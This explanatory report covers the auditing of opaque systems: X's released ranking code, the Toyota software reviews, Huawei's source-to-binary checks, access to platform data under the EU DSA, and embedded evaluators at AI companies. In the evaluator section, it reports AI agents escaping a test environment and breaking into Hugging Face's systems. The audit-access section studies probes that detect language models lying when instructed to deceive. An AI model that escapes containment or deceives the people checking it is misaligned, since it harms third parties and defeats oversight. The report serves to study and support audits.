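The release shows all of this except the real weights. The released code sets every weight to zero, which would give every post a score of zero, so X must set the real values somewhere else. These values can decide which post ranks higher. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply, while post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. If likes and replies each have a weight of 1, A scores 0.102 and B scores 0.05. In documentation from 2023, a reply had 27 times the weight of a like. With that ratio, A scores 0.154 and B scores 0.31.

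Bekavac and Mayer sorted components into four classes and found 13 dead ends. The last column shows how many of the dead ends fall into each class.

| Class | What an outsider can see | Example | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 | 0 |
| II: parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X uses | The factor of 0.75 for authors the viewer doesn't follow, which X can override | 3 |
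| III: interface only | A request to another service, and what comes back | The component that attaches labels from Grok, X's language model | 6 |
| IV: opaque | Only a name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts, which X selects for extra distribution | 4 |

The reputation formula shows how much an outsider can do with a Class I component. It converts an account's raw score r, which is based on who follows whom, to 130 + 5.21 × ln(r), rounded and kept between 0 and 100. If r is 0.001, the account gets 94, before a later adjustment for accounts that follow many more people than follow them. Anyone can repeat this calculation, but X hasn't released the data needed to find a real account's r.

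### Dead ends and unused code

The 13 dead ends cover much of what decides who sees a post:

- **Ranking:** The release lacks the Navi model, an alternative model called Phoenix, the real values of the weights, the service that scores how well a post matches a viewer's interests, and the data and settings behind the reputation scores.
- **Grok:** It lacks the process that produces Grok's labels, the definitions of those labels, and the codes for its topic categories.
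- **Selected content and accounts:** It lacks the source of the evergreen table, the process that fills a similar index of videos, and the source of every verification badge except the blue one.
- **Video:** It lacks the whole product behind a row of videos in the For You timeline.
- **Switches:** It doesn't show whether X has turned on Grok's labels, Phoenix, the evergreen channels or certain logs.

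An auditor therefore can't tell from the code how much a blue tick helps a post. The 2023 code gave part of the answer, because it multiplied the scores of blue-tick authors by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 release doesn't include those boosts. Navi now receives the author's blue-tick status as an input, and the tick could raise a post's score, lower it or have no effect. Someone with access to Navi could find out by scoring the same posts twice, once with the tick and once without. Bekavac and Mayer couldn't run this test, but a future auditor can learn from their work what to ask X for.

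The third step, checking that the timeline reaches the code, saved them from the serious mistake of counting 36 settings among the things X has withheld. The 2025 update rebuilt For You around a single pipeline, meaning a fixed sequence of steps, but left three pipelines from 2023 in the repository. The old files refer to 36 settings that the 2025 release doesn't define. X had defined all of them in its July 2023 release, and the new timeline doesn't use them.

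The unused settings include filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links to competitors' sites. A reader who didn't check whether the settings were in use could have reported that X's current system suppresses its rivals. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that they would have produced false findings of this kind without that check.

The check follows the connections in the released code, but X may connect things differently on its own servers. Musk said in 2023 that X would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the public repository has had only two substantial updates since it opened. In January 2026 X published a separate, rewritten version, which Bekavac and Mayer did not examine. Their findings are good evidence about the code X released in 2025, but much weaker evidence about what its users see today.

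### What Grok's labels hide

Grok can attach 13 pieces of information to each post, including whether it is spam, how much it resembles "slop", and what it is about. Four filters can then remove posts that Grok has labeled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The code for these filters is easy to read, but the release contains no definition of spam, so an auditor can't check whether Grok applies the label more readily to some groups or opinions than to others.

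X's 2023 release included the training code for a more conventional abuse-detection model and the eight labels it used, but not the trained model. A researcher who later got access to the model could have studied how it separated abusive posts from others. Grok is harder to examine this way, and it may give the same post a different label if run again.

Grok labels each post once, and X stores the labels. To explain why a filter removed a post in March, an auditor needs the label stored in March, because Grok might label the post differently if run again. Bekavac and Mayer think X should publish Grok's instructions and its performance on each label, but say that even full access to the model wouldn't let an auditor reliably repeat past decisions.

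One of the labels records whether a post leans left, right or neither. According to a comment in the code, X uses the label only for metrics, and it doesn't affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. The code can log how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts each viewer received, but this logging is turned off in the release. A service outside the release could use the label or the log for something else. An auditor can therefore use the published code to show that a use of the label exists, but not to rule one out.

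### Two reviews of Toyota's software

Auditors with much more access can still disagree. After many drivers reported that their Toyotas had accelerated on their own, the US traffic safety agency asked NASA whether the cars' electronics could be the cause. Toyota had already recalled cars for accelerator pedals that stuck and floor mats that trapped the pedal.

NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) focused on the 2005 Camry. NASA's engineers had unrestricted access to its design and source code, and could question Toyota's engineers through an interpreter. From mid-April to mid-August 2010, they examined more than 280,000 lines of code, using several programs that search code for common mistakes and another that explores the many orders in which a system's tasks can run. They also built models of the software and compared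 them with real cars.

They found no software defect that could cause unintended acceleration by itself. They found one pedal with an electrical fault that could theoretically cause it if combined with a specific second fault, but repair records didn't suggest that this was happening on the road.

NASA warned that the lack of proof did not rule out the electronics as a cause of the reported incidents. This caveat is easy to miss in the U.S. Department of Transportation's announcement, in which a NASA engineer said there was "no evidence that a malfunction in electronics caused large unintended accelerations".

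In October 2013, an Oklahoma jury heard a different assessment in *Bookout v. Toyota*, a case about a 2007 crash that injured the driver of a 2005 Camry and killed her passenger. Michael Barr, a software engineer who had led a team that studied Toyota's code for well over a year, testified for the plaintiffs. He said the code had defects that could cause unintended acceleration. The jury awarded $3 million. Toyota disagreed with the verdict but settled before the jury could add punitive damages.

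The two reviews differed partly because they relied on different facts. NASA listed two protections against corrupted data: memory that detects and corrects its own errors, and second copies of important values. Barr testified that the 2005 Camry's main processor didn't have error-correcting memory, although Toyota had said it did. He also found that the software kept no second copy of some critical data, including the target throttle angle.

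Barr's team also checked Toyota's calculation of how much of the stack its software used. The stack is an area of memory for temporary work, and a program that runs out of room there can overwrite whatever is stored next to it. Toyota had calculated that the software used at most 41%. Barr put the figure at 94%, not counting functions that call themselves, which could use still more.

The teams also looked for different things. NASA tried to find a complete path from an initial error to an open throttle, but couldn't show that the software's internal data would become corrupted. The plaintiffs' experts assumed that some data had become corrupted and asked whether the car could handle it. When they stopped one important task in a running Camry, the software lost control of the throttle.

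One safeguard NASA described shows why this second approach can be revealing. The Camry had a watchdog timer, which restarts the processor unless the software keeps resetting it. NASA reported that the lowest-priority task did the resetting. If that task stops, the timer restarts the processor, but the timer alone won't detect that a higher-priority task has stopped while the lowest-priority one keeps running.

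Barr gave strong evidence that the safeguards were weak, but weaker evidence about what happened in the crash. As NASA had noted, the car could not record the state of its software after such an event, so nobody could check whether a task had stopped. The jury only had to decide what was more likely than not in one crash, while NASA wanted to know whether the electronics explained a set of drivers' reports. NASA also never ruled out a software fault, so the two conclusions conflict less than they seem to.

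Toyota's code was secret, so other engineers couldn't settle the argument by reading it. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a vehicle safety consultancy, complained that the traffic agency had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how the agency and NASA had reached their conclusions.

### Matching the code to the running system

Both Toyota teams also tested real cars, which helped connect what they read with what the software did. An auditor who only reads source code has to trust that the company supplied the right code. Computers run a binary, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. A company could hand over clean source code and run a binary built from something else, by mistake or on purpose.

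An auditor can check this with a reproducible build, which means a build that gives the same binary every time anyone repeats it:

1. The company supplies the source code, the exact versions of the compiler and other build tools, and their settings.
2. The auditor builds the program on a clean computer.
3. The auditor copies the binary from a machine that is in use.
4. The auditor compares the two, usually by calculating a hash of each. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes.

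If the hashes match, the auditor has very good evidence that the running program came from that source code. If they differ, the source code may still be the same. Some build tools, for example, write the current time into the binary or combine files in whatever order the disk lists them. Engineers can make a build reproducible by using a fixed timestamp, sorting the files and using the same version of every tool.

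Matching binaries don't rule out a compromised compiler. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that someone could alter a compiler to secretly add a back door to the programs it built. If the company and the auditor both used that compiler, their binaries would match and both would contain the back door. An auditor worried about this can check the compiler with a second one from a different source.

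Britain's experience with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, shows how hard it can be even to reach the point of comparing binaries. In 2010 the company opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Its staff, who had high-level government security clearance, examined the source code of Huawei products used in British networks. Huawei owned the centre, but a board chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, oversaw it. Yearly audits by the accounting firm Ernst & Young raised no major concerns about the centre's independence.

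The centre had originally received only part of the code. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) reports that Huawei supplied all of it again during 2017, and that every new package contained more code than before. Huawei and the centre then tried to make reproducible builds of four products, and had managed one by the time of the report.

A year later, no British network was using that version, because it didn't work with other software already in place. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* traced the difficulties to the way Huawei built its software. Its build computers held leftovers from earlier builds, and some of the tools were obsolete or gave different results each time. The centre couldn't easily recreate these conditions in Banbury.

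The board could therefore give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks from Huawei's equipment in the long term. One reason was that nobody could be confident that the code in Banbury was the code running in the networks. The other was the code's poor quality. With a staff of 38, the centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to network operators. Some faults it had found in earlier versions were still there.

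According to Dark Reading's *UK Watchdog Criticizes Huawei for Lax Software Security, Development*, the board found that Huawei's software contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used security library, from four versions. It also contained 304 partial copies from 14 versions. If someone discovers a flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei's engineers may have to find and fix it in many places, and an auditor who sees the fix in one copy can't assume that the others are safe.

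The National Cyber Security Centre didn't think that interference by the Chinese state had caused the defects. But careless engineering can leave the same openings for an attacker. Huawei said in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* that it took the concerns "very seriously", and pointed out that the board had not called British networks more vulnerable than the year before.

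Huawei later made progress on matching its code to its products. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) confirmed that the company had supplied eight builds in 2020 that the centre could link to their source code. Huawei had also fixed the vulnerabilities that the centre reported that year. But the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of the software. It had explained in 2019 that a match between source and binary does not guarantee that the code is well made or secure.

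These checks are even harder for an online platform. The British centre could in principle copy a binary from equipment in a network, but X's recommender runs on X's own servers, where an outsider can't copy anything. Even if the source code matched the running program exactly, the match wouldn't cover the weights and switches, which X can change without changing the code.

An outsider can still test some predictions. According to X's released code, for example, the main ranking pipeline should drop every post more than 48 hours old. If test accounts saw many older posts in the For You timeline, X would either be running different code or be adding those posts by another route, such as the row of videos. If they saw none, that would be some evidence that X applies the 48-hour rule, but not that it runs the rest of the released code.

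### AI tools for reading code

Older programs that read code for auditors mostly search for known patterns. NASA had to supplement its standard tools with special ones and manual inspection because Toyota's code followed the company's own rules. A language model can answer more open questions, such as where a value comes from, and can trace that value through files that use different names for it.

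In their audit of X, Bekavac and Mayer used several versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus to find definitions and trace references across source files. They then checked every claim about the code against the archived version. These checks are good at catching connections the models invented but less useful for finding ones they overlooked, since checking the 13 dead ends on the list can't reveal any that were left off it.

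There is firmer evidence on how many security flaws such tools can find. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems searched about 54 million lines of code. Together they found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted and 18 real flaws that were already in the code.

Success in finding security flaws may not carry over to other audits. A tool that suspects a security flaw can often confirm it by making the program crash. A crash can't confirm that a recommender favours paying users, so a person has to trace the logic through the code, and may then find that the answer depends on a model that isn't included with it.

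Auditors can estimate how much a search missed by doing a second one. Suppose the first search finds 13 dead ends and the second finds 12, and 11 appear on both lists. The second search found 11 of the first 13, or about 85%. If its 12 are also about 85% of all the dead ends, the total is about 14, which is the number on the two lists combined. If the lists shared only six, the same calculation would give 26, and the auditor would know to keep looking.

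This works only if the two searches are independent and every dead end is about equally easy to find. Two runs of the same model will probably miss the same things, which would make the estimate too low, so a different model or, better, a person should do the second search.

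## Obtaining access from the company or by law

X's published code lacks the model that ranks posts and the weights that turn its predictions into a score. No amount of careful reading will supply them, so an auditor who needs them has to get them from X. Companies have given outsiders code, models or, more often, data under four kinds of arrangement. These differ in who chooses the question, who holds the data and who may publish:

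| Arrangement | Question | Data | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | The researcher's, if the platform accepts the project | On servers that the platform runs or approves | By the researcher, after the platform has checked what leaves the servers |
| Voluntary collaboration | Agreed between the researchers and the company | With the company | By the researchers, on terms the company has accepted |
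| Access by law (EU) | The researcher's, if it concerns a systemic risk in the EU | Wherever the regulator decides | By the researcher, who must make the results free to read |
| Embedded evaluator | The evaluator's, within the scope agreed with the company | Inside the company | By the evaluator, after the company has removed confidential details |

### Research interfaces

Researchers used to get much of their data from free official tools. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free interface for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). TikTok and Meta now meet their duty under Article 40(12) of the DSA to share public data mainly through dedicated research interfaces. A researcher applies to the platform, signs its contract and then searches posts on servers the platform controls.

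Bekavac and Mayer, who audited X's code, tested two of these interfaces in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*. They ran one test account on Instagram around the 2024 US election and one on TikTok around the 2025 German election, and saved more than 4,000 posts as the platforms served them. They then worked out how much of this material researchers could get through the Meta Content Library and TikTok's Research API:

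| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Posts available to researchers | about 75% | about 50% |
| Data fields available for such a post | 17% | 42% |

The 50% for Instagram reflects a rule that Meta has since changed. For much of the period, researchers had full access only to accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49% of the posts came from accounts with fewer. Meta lowered the minimum to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. The 100-follower minimum would exclude only 2.5% of the posts.

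TikTok has no follower limit, and much of its gap probably comes from posts that were no longer online. By 4 March 2025, only 77% of the saved TikTok posts were still up, including 54% of the political posts and 79% of the others. Bekavac and Mayer couldn't tell whether TikTok or the author had removed a post. Removals make harmful content hard to audit, because a video that TikTok takes down for breaking its rules also disappears from the interface. At least a third of the missing videos had passed 100,000 views.

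The figures for data fields are less reliable. TikTok's comes from an older comparison, from July 2023, of the 32 fields in the Research API with the 186 that TikTok sent to a browser. Instagram's comes from a single post with 236 fields, of which the interface supplied 100. Many of the missing fields may be useless to an auditor. But some, judging by their names, record whether Instagram suspected that AI had made a post, or why it refused to let the author pay to promote it, which an auditor studying how Instagram treats posts would want to know.

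Neither interface supplies livestreams or Stories, the Instagram posts that normally vanish after a day. Meta also allows only 1,000 queries a week. The test accounts were shown 200 to 300 posts during about an hour of browsing each day, so if each post took one query to find, the weekly allowance would cover about four days of one person's feed.

The contracts add further limits. Researchers must analyse the data in approved environments, where the platform can review their results before they export them. Meta forbids linking its data to other datasets without written approval. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete whatever has disappeared from the interface, so a second team checking a finding may have different posts.

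The study followed only two accounts, both focused on politics and active around an election, when platforms may remove more posts than usual. The percentages could be quite different for cooking videos. Still, other auditors who rely on a research interface can copy the method by running a few test accounts alongside the interface to see what is missing.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

Only an experiment, not a research interface, can show what would happen if the platform ranked posts differently, and the company is in the best position to run one. In 2020 Meta agreed to run several with a group of outside academics. In one, consenting Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed for three months around the US presidential election, with more than 20,000 participants on each platform. When Piccardi and colleagues later changed people's feeds on X without the company's help,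 their final sample was 1,256 people.

The academics had the final say over their papers, and Meta couldn't block a result it disliked, but Meta held the raw data. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase "independence by permission" for arrangements in which researchers state their hypotheses and the platform tests them. The phrase comes from the title of an article by Michael Wagner, the official independent observer of the Meta project.

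In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues criticised the research in a letter to *Science*. Meta had temporarily changed its ranking because of the election while the study was under way. According to Pierri and colleagues, the research didn't reveal these changes and so made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally are.

Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose that untrustworthy sources make up 10% of an ordinary ranked feed, 6% of a feed under the emergency ranking and 8% of a chronological feed. An experiment during the emergency compares 8% with 6%, and readers conclude that Meta's algorithm protects people from misinformation. The same experiment in an ordinary month would compare 8% with 10% and suggest the opposite. Because Meta assigned people to feeds at random, either comparison would be valid for the months it covered, but readers would be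 wrong to apply the first one to ordinary times.

Representatives of Meta and the chief editors of *Science* commented publicly on the dispute. In Meta's favour, Facebook executives had spoken about emergency measures before the election, so the existence of these measures was no secret. But readers of the study also needed to know which measures were in force, when, and how much they changed the feed. Przemyslaw Grabowicz, a co-author of Pierri's article, helped write the original criticism, so the article is not a neutral account of the dispute.

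Freedom to publish didn't solve this problem, because outside academics can't report a ranking change they don't know about. Wagner, the observer, concluded that independent research needs laws such as the DSA.

### Legal access under Article 40(4)

Article 40(4) of the DSA lets a regulator, instead of the company, decide whether a researcher gets non-public data from one of the largest platforms or search engines. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure, gives examples of what researchers can ask for, including individual people's viewing histories, the data a platform uses to personalise recommendations, the results of its live experiments and logs of changes to its moderation systems. Most of this cannot be obtained by any method described so far.

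A request goes through these steps:

1. The researcher works out what to ask for. Platforms have to publish catalogues of their data, but researchers may also request data that a catalogue leaves out.
2. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in their university's country or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. For most of the big platforms, that is Ireland. According to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, researchers outside the EU can also apply, as long as they study risks within it.
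3. If the application went to the university's country, the regulator there gives a preliminary opinion and passes it on. The regulator in the platform's country makes the decision.
4. That regulator has 80 working days, or longer if it can justify a delay, to send the platform a "reasoned request" or tell the researcher why it won't. The request sets the dates and conditions of access. The platform may have to send the data to the researcher, for example, or the researcher may have to analyse them in a secure environment that logs every visit.
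5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on one of two grounds. It can say that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger its security or its confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator has 15 days to decide.
6. If the platform disagrees with the decision, it has five working days to ask for mediation, which it must pay for. The regulator can refuse to take part. Otherwise the two sides have 20 working days from the platform's request to choose a mediator and begin, and at most 40 more to finish. If they can't agree, the regulator's decision stands.
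7. The platform gives access and supplies whatever the researcher needs to understand the data, such as codebooks and records of changes. Such a record might have alerted the academics in the Meta project to the emergency ranking.

If the regulator and the platform both use all the time allowed, these steps take 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months. That excludes public holidays, extensions and any lawsuit, which the platform can file at any point during mediation.

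### A refused request

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi describe what happened to one of the earliest requests. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study the 2024 Romanian presidential election. Hidden payments to influencers and money from livestreams had apparently helped some candidates spread their message on TikTok. The team asked for public posts that TikTok's Research API didn't reliably return, and for non-public data such as user reports and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines.

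They applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. On 19 February 2026 the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, turned them down. A researcher has to meet seven criteria, which Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* summarises, and the team had failed five:

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Works for a research organisation | Failed: the documents were not in English or Irish |
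| Is independent of commercial interests | Failed: too little detail |
| Has disclosed the project's funding | Apparently met |
| Can keep the data secure and confidential | Failed: too little proof |
| Needs these data, for this long | Failed: too little justification |
| Will study systemic risks in the EU | Apparently met |
| Will publish the results free of charge | Failed: unclear what they could publish without breaching data protection |

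At least some of these failures had little to do with the merits of the project. All three researchers worked full time at universities, but they hadn't proved it in a language the Irish regulator accepts. Two of them had even taken part in an EU-backed pilot on putting Article 40 into practice. The refusal also doesn't show whether TikTok was willing to share the data, because the request was rejected before TikTok had to decide.

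Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They wrote the application like a research grant application, and concluded that they should have treated it as a legal proceeding under Irish law. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They also admit that they applied too early, before the regulators had published much guidance, and that incomplete applications take up space in a long queue. They don't think the standard of proof is too high, given how sensitive the data are.

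The standard may still favour rich universities. Pierri and colleagues point out that researchers often need a grant to pay for the time and legal help involved in applying for data, but need data to win the grant.

Other applicants have fared no better so far. *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. In *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026), a Commission official said that nobody had obtained access yet but that regulators were getting closer to granting it. In mid-September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators still hadn't approved any applications, according to notes on the talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

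By early December, more than 13 months after the portal opened, no approval appeared to be public. Hunsky (2026), in *AKOS*, reports that the Slovenian regulator had scheduled an event for 2 December to introduce researchers to the procedure. An auditor planning a study for 2027 would be unwise to rely on this route alone.

### Objections from the platforms

While the EU was drawing up these rules, platforms argued that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers would handle them carelessly. According to Bruns, Weller pointed out that the same platforms regularly sell such data. That is a fair reply to the charge that researchers can't be trusted, but the privacy risk remains. Cambridge Analytica, for example, got Facebook users' data through an academic's app.

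The EU's rules deal with privacy mainly by setting conditions on access. The regulator can keep the data in a secure environment and consult the data protection authorities. The European Commission also states that Article 40(4) legally obliges the platform to share the data, which gives it a basis under privacy law for doing so. A platform therefore can't refuse a valid request merely because it concerns personal data.

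Similarly, a platform can ask for stricter security to protect trade secrets, but its commercial interests aren't an automatic reason to refuse access. This seems a sensible compromise for something like the weights in X's ranking formula. A researcher could calculate in a secure environment how much a blue tick helps a post, then publish the answer but not the weights.

Platforms have also tried to narrow what counts as data. Neither the DSA nor the detailed rules define the word, and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies exploit this by taking "data" to mean aggregated, anonymised datasets that they have defined in advance. An average over a million users would protect everyone's privacy but couldn't show whether one 16-year-old's feed had filled up with diet videos. The Commission's examples of data include individual viewing histories, so the narrow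 reading looks hard to defend.

A court may have to decide whether a researcher is entitled to access. Pierri and colleagues report that some platforms, in meetings with researchers and campaign groups, alluded to possible legal action against them. Matheson, an Irish law firm, has told clients that a platform may need to appeal as soon as it receives a request if it thinks the researcher is entitled to nothing. The firm expects case law to develop quickly.

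The Commission fined X in December 2025 over researchers' access to data, though only public data. On 15 July 2026 it accepted X's compliance plan. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised to process applications faster, charge nothing for the data, stop forbidding eligible researchers to scrape public posts, and improve its public archive of advertisements.

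The national regulators' joint board had called the plan insufficient a month earlier, largely because of how X proposed to audit its own compliance. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. X has six months to make the changes, so researchers may have to wait until January 2027 to see whether they work. An outside auditor will then check them, and X must carry out any recommendations. The Commission is also responsible for enforcing platforms' duty to provide access to non-public data, but a platform can hardly breach that duty until a regulator sends it a request.

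### Embedded evaluators in AI companies

AI companies have given outsiders more access than platforms have, although until recently they tightly controlled what the outsiders could publish. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI let METR see the model's unedited reasoning and use a version without the usual safeguards. But METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report.

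A report produced under terms like these still has value, but readers can't tell what the company removed. METR has tried to reduce this problem by commenting on the redactions itself. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR on this, but METR has much less reason than the companies to hide something.

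An investigation in August 2026 had stricter limits. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside inquiry into the break-in. Three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could investigate seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public.

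Two later arrangements gave evaluators more freedom. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) set out the terms:

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
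| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | The evaluators publish independently |
| The company's rights | To require narrow redactions | To redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic's terms look better for finding something unexpected. If METR's staff can move around the company much as employees do, they may come across a problem that nobody thought to put in a contract. An evaluator with an agreed scope might have to negotiate again before following a lead outside it. OpenAI's terms have a different advantage, since four organisations with different methods are less likely to all overlook the same thing. Anthropic also has other evaluators, but they get less access than METR and have weaker rights to publish.

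How much either company can hold back depends on how it uses its right to redact. Almost everything inside an AI company is confidential in some sense, so OpenAI's right to redact could be very broad. The word "narrow" sounds stricter, but it is also open to interpretation. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if the company releases the model in the meantime.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison fits their daily work better than their legal position. A bank examiner works for a public authority and the bank can't end the examination, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic invited them.

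### How much access an audit needs

Auditors usually ask for as much access as they can get, while companies offer as little as they can. Goyal and colleagues tested how much difference access makes, and whether an auditor could make up for a lack of it with more data or more computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job, and varied three things:

- **Access** started with the audited model's final answer. The next level added the probabilities or raw scores behind the answer, and further levels added the model's internal layers, beginning with the one closest to the output.
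- **Data** meant the number of queries whose answers the probe could use.
- **Computing power** meant the size of the probe.

They ran every combination 64 times on each of three tasks.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, which is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. A lender's model might approve 60% of one group and 45% of the other, a gap of 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models on artificial data, deliberately giving some larger gaps than others. The probe estimated each model's gap from between 4 and 100 queries and the model's responses to them.

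In the task on manipulated answers, the probe had to detect when a company answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different query. The researchers chose a substitute query that changed the prediction but left the model about as confident as before. They used 1,500 small models for this task.

The third task was to detect lies by four large language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether simple statements were true, and were sometimes instructed to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

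For the second and third tasks, the researchers scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen lie, or manipulated answer, than to a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. For the fairness gap, they measured the average error, so a larger reduction is better.

| Task | More queries | More access | A larger probe |
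|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, if the probe was fairly large | Cut the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Manipulated answers | Helped up to about 100 queries, mostly with good access | Raised AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Rarely helped |
| Lies | Raised AUROC by 0.17 without internal layers and 0.06 with them | The layer nearest the output added 0.13, and each further layer 0.01 or less | Added at most 0.035 with 3,000 replies |

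Access mattered little for measuring the fairness gap because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, and an auditor who can see enough outputs has the information needed. If the same is true of platforms, a researcher who wants to know whether a site shows a job advertisement equally often to men and women would gain more from a higher query limit than from examining the inside of the ranking model.

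The importance of computing power may partly reflect the choice of method. An auditor could also estimate the gap by subtracting one group's average prediction from the other's, which takes almost no computing. The probe needed more because it had to learn the task from examples. It also learned from over 1,000 models whose true gaps the researchers knew, a resource real auditors rarely have. Goyal and colleagues present their results as the least an auditor could achieve with given resources, and accept that other methods might do better.

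When answers were manipulated, no amount of data or computing power could replace access. A probe given only a yes or no did no better than guessing, because both are plausible answers to almost any query. Access to raw scores helped, as did access to the internal layers nearest the model's input and output. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it retained more information about the query the model had actually received.

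This result matters for audits of companies that might have something to hide, but it covers only one way of cheating, in which the company passes on a real model's internal values for the wrong query. A company could instead give the auditor a cleaned-up model that it doesn't use for its customers, and the experiment doesn't show whether a probe would detect that.

An auditor trying to detect lies could partly make up for limited access with more data. With 3,000 replies but no view of the internal layers, the probe scored 0.90 on average. With one internal layer, it scored 0.92 with only 100 replies and 0.98 with 3,000. A company worried about its secrets could therefore show an auditor one layer instead of all of them, with very little loss to the audit. With the reply text alone, however, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and only 0.78 on Mistral, which was also the one model where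 deeper layers kept helping. A rule that gave every auditor the same access would therefore suit some models better than others.

The probes also scored much lower on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. In one of these tests, models pretended not to know the answer to a question from a user who had said they wanted to do harm. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC was 0.99 for the familiar lies and 0.67 for the new ones, with one new kind close to guessing. Extra training data often made the probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lies, and extra access did the same for some of them.

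Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of being told to lie, rather than lying itself. A model that deceives people in real use may not have been told to, so an auditor would need examples of deception without instructions before relying on a probe to find it.

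## Judging whether an audit's findings can be trusted

Most people who rely on an audit see only the finished report and can't repeat the tests. They can still look for signs that the system behaved differently during the audit, that the auditor depended on the company, that the system has changed since, or that the auditor claimed more than the evidence supports.

### Systems that behave differently when tested

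Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three diesel vehicles with portable exhaust-measuring equipment and drove them around California. Researchers in Europe had found that diesel cars on the road emitted four to seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and the team wanted to see how American models compared.

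The American limit was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre. The team's five routes were a highway, three city routes and a mountain road. Two of the vehicles also took the official test in a California laboratory, where a vehicle runs on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds.

| Vehicle | Road emissions, compared with the limit | Laboratory emissions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
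| B | 5 to 20 times | 0.016 g/km, under 40% of the limit |
| C | At or below it, except on the mountain road (about 10 times) | Not tested |

Even at the low end of its range, vehicle A emitted about 30 times as much per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. The team had checked the vehicles for faults and compared the portable equipment with the laboratory's. They also started the road tests with warm engines, which should have lowered the vehicles' road emissions relative to the laboratory test, because that test includes a cold start, when engines usually emit more.

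Vehicle B also made a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but met it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, so anyone who had tested it only on those stretches would have found nothing wrong.

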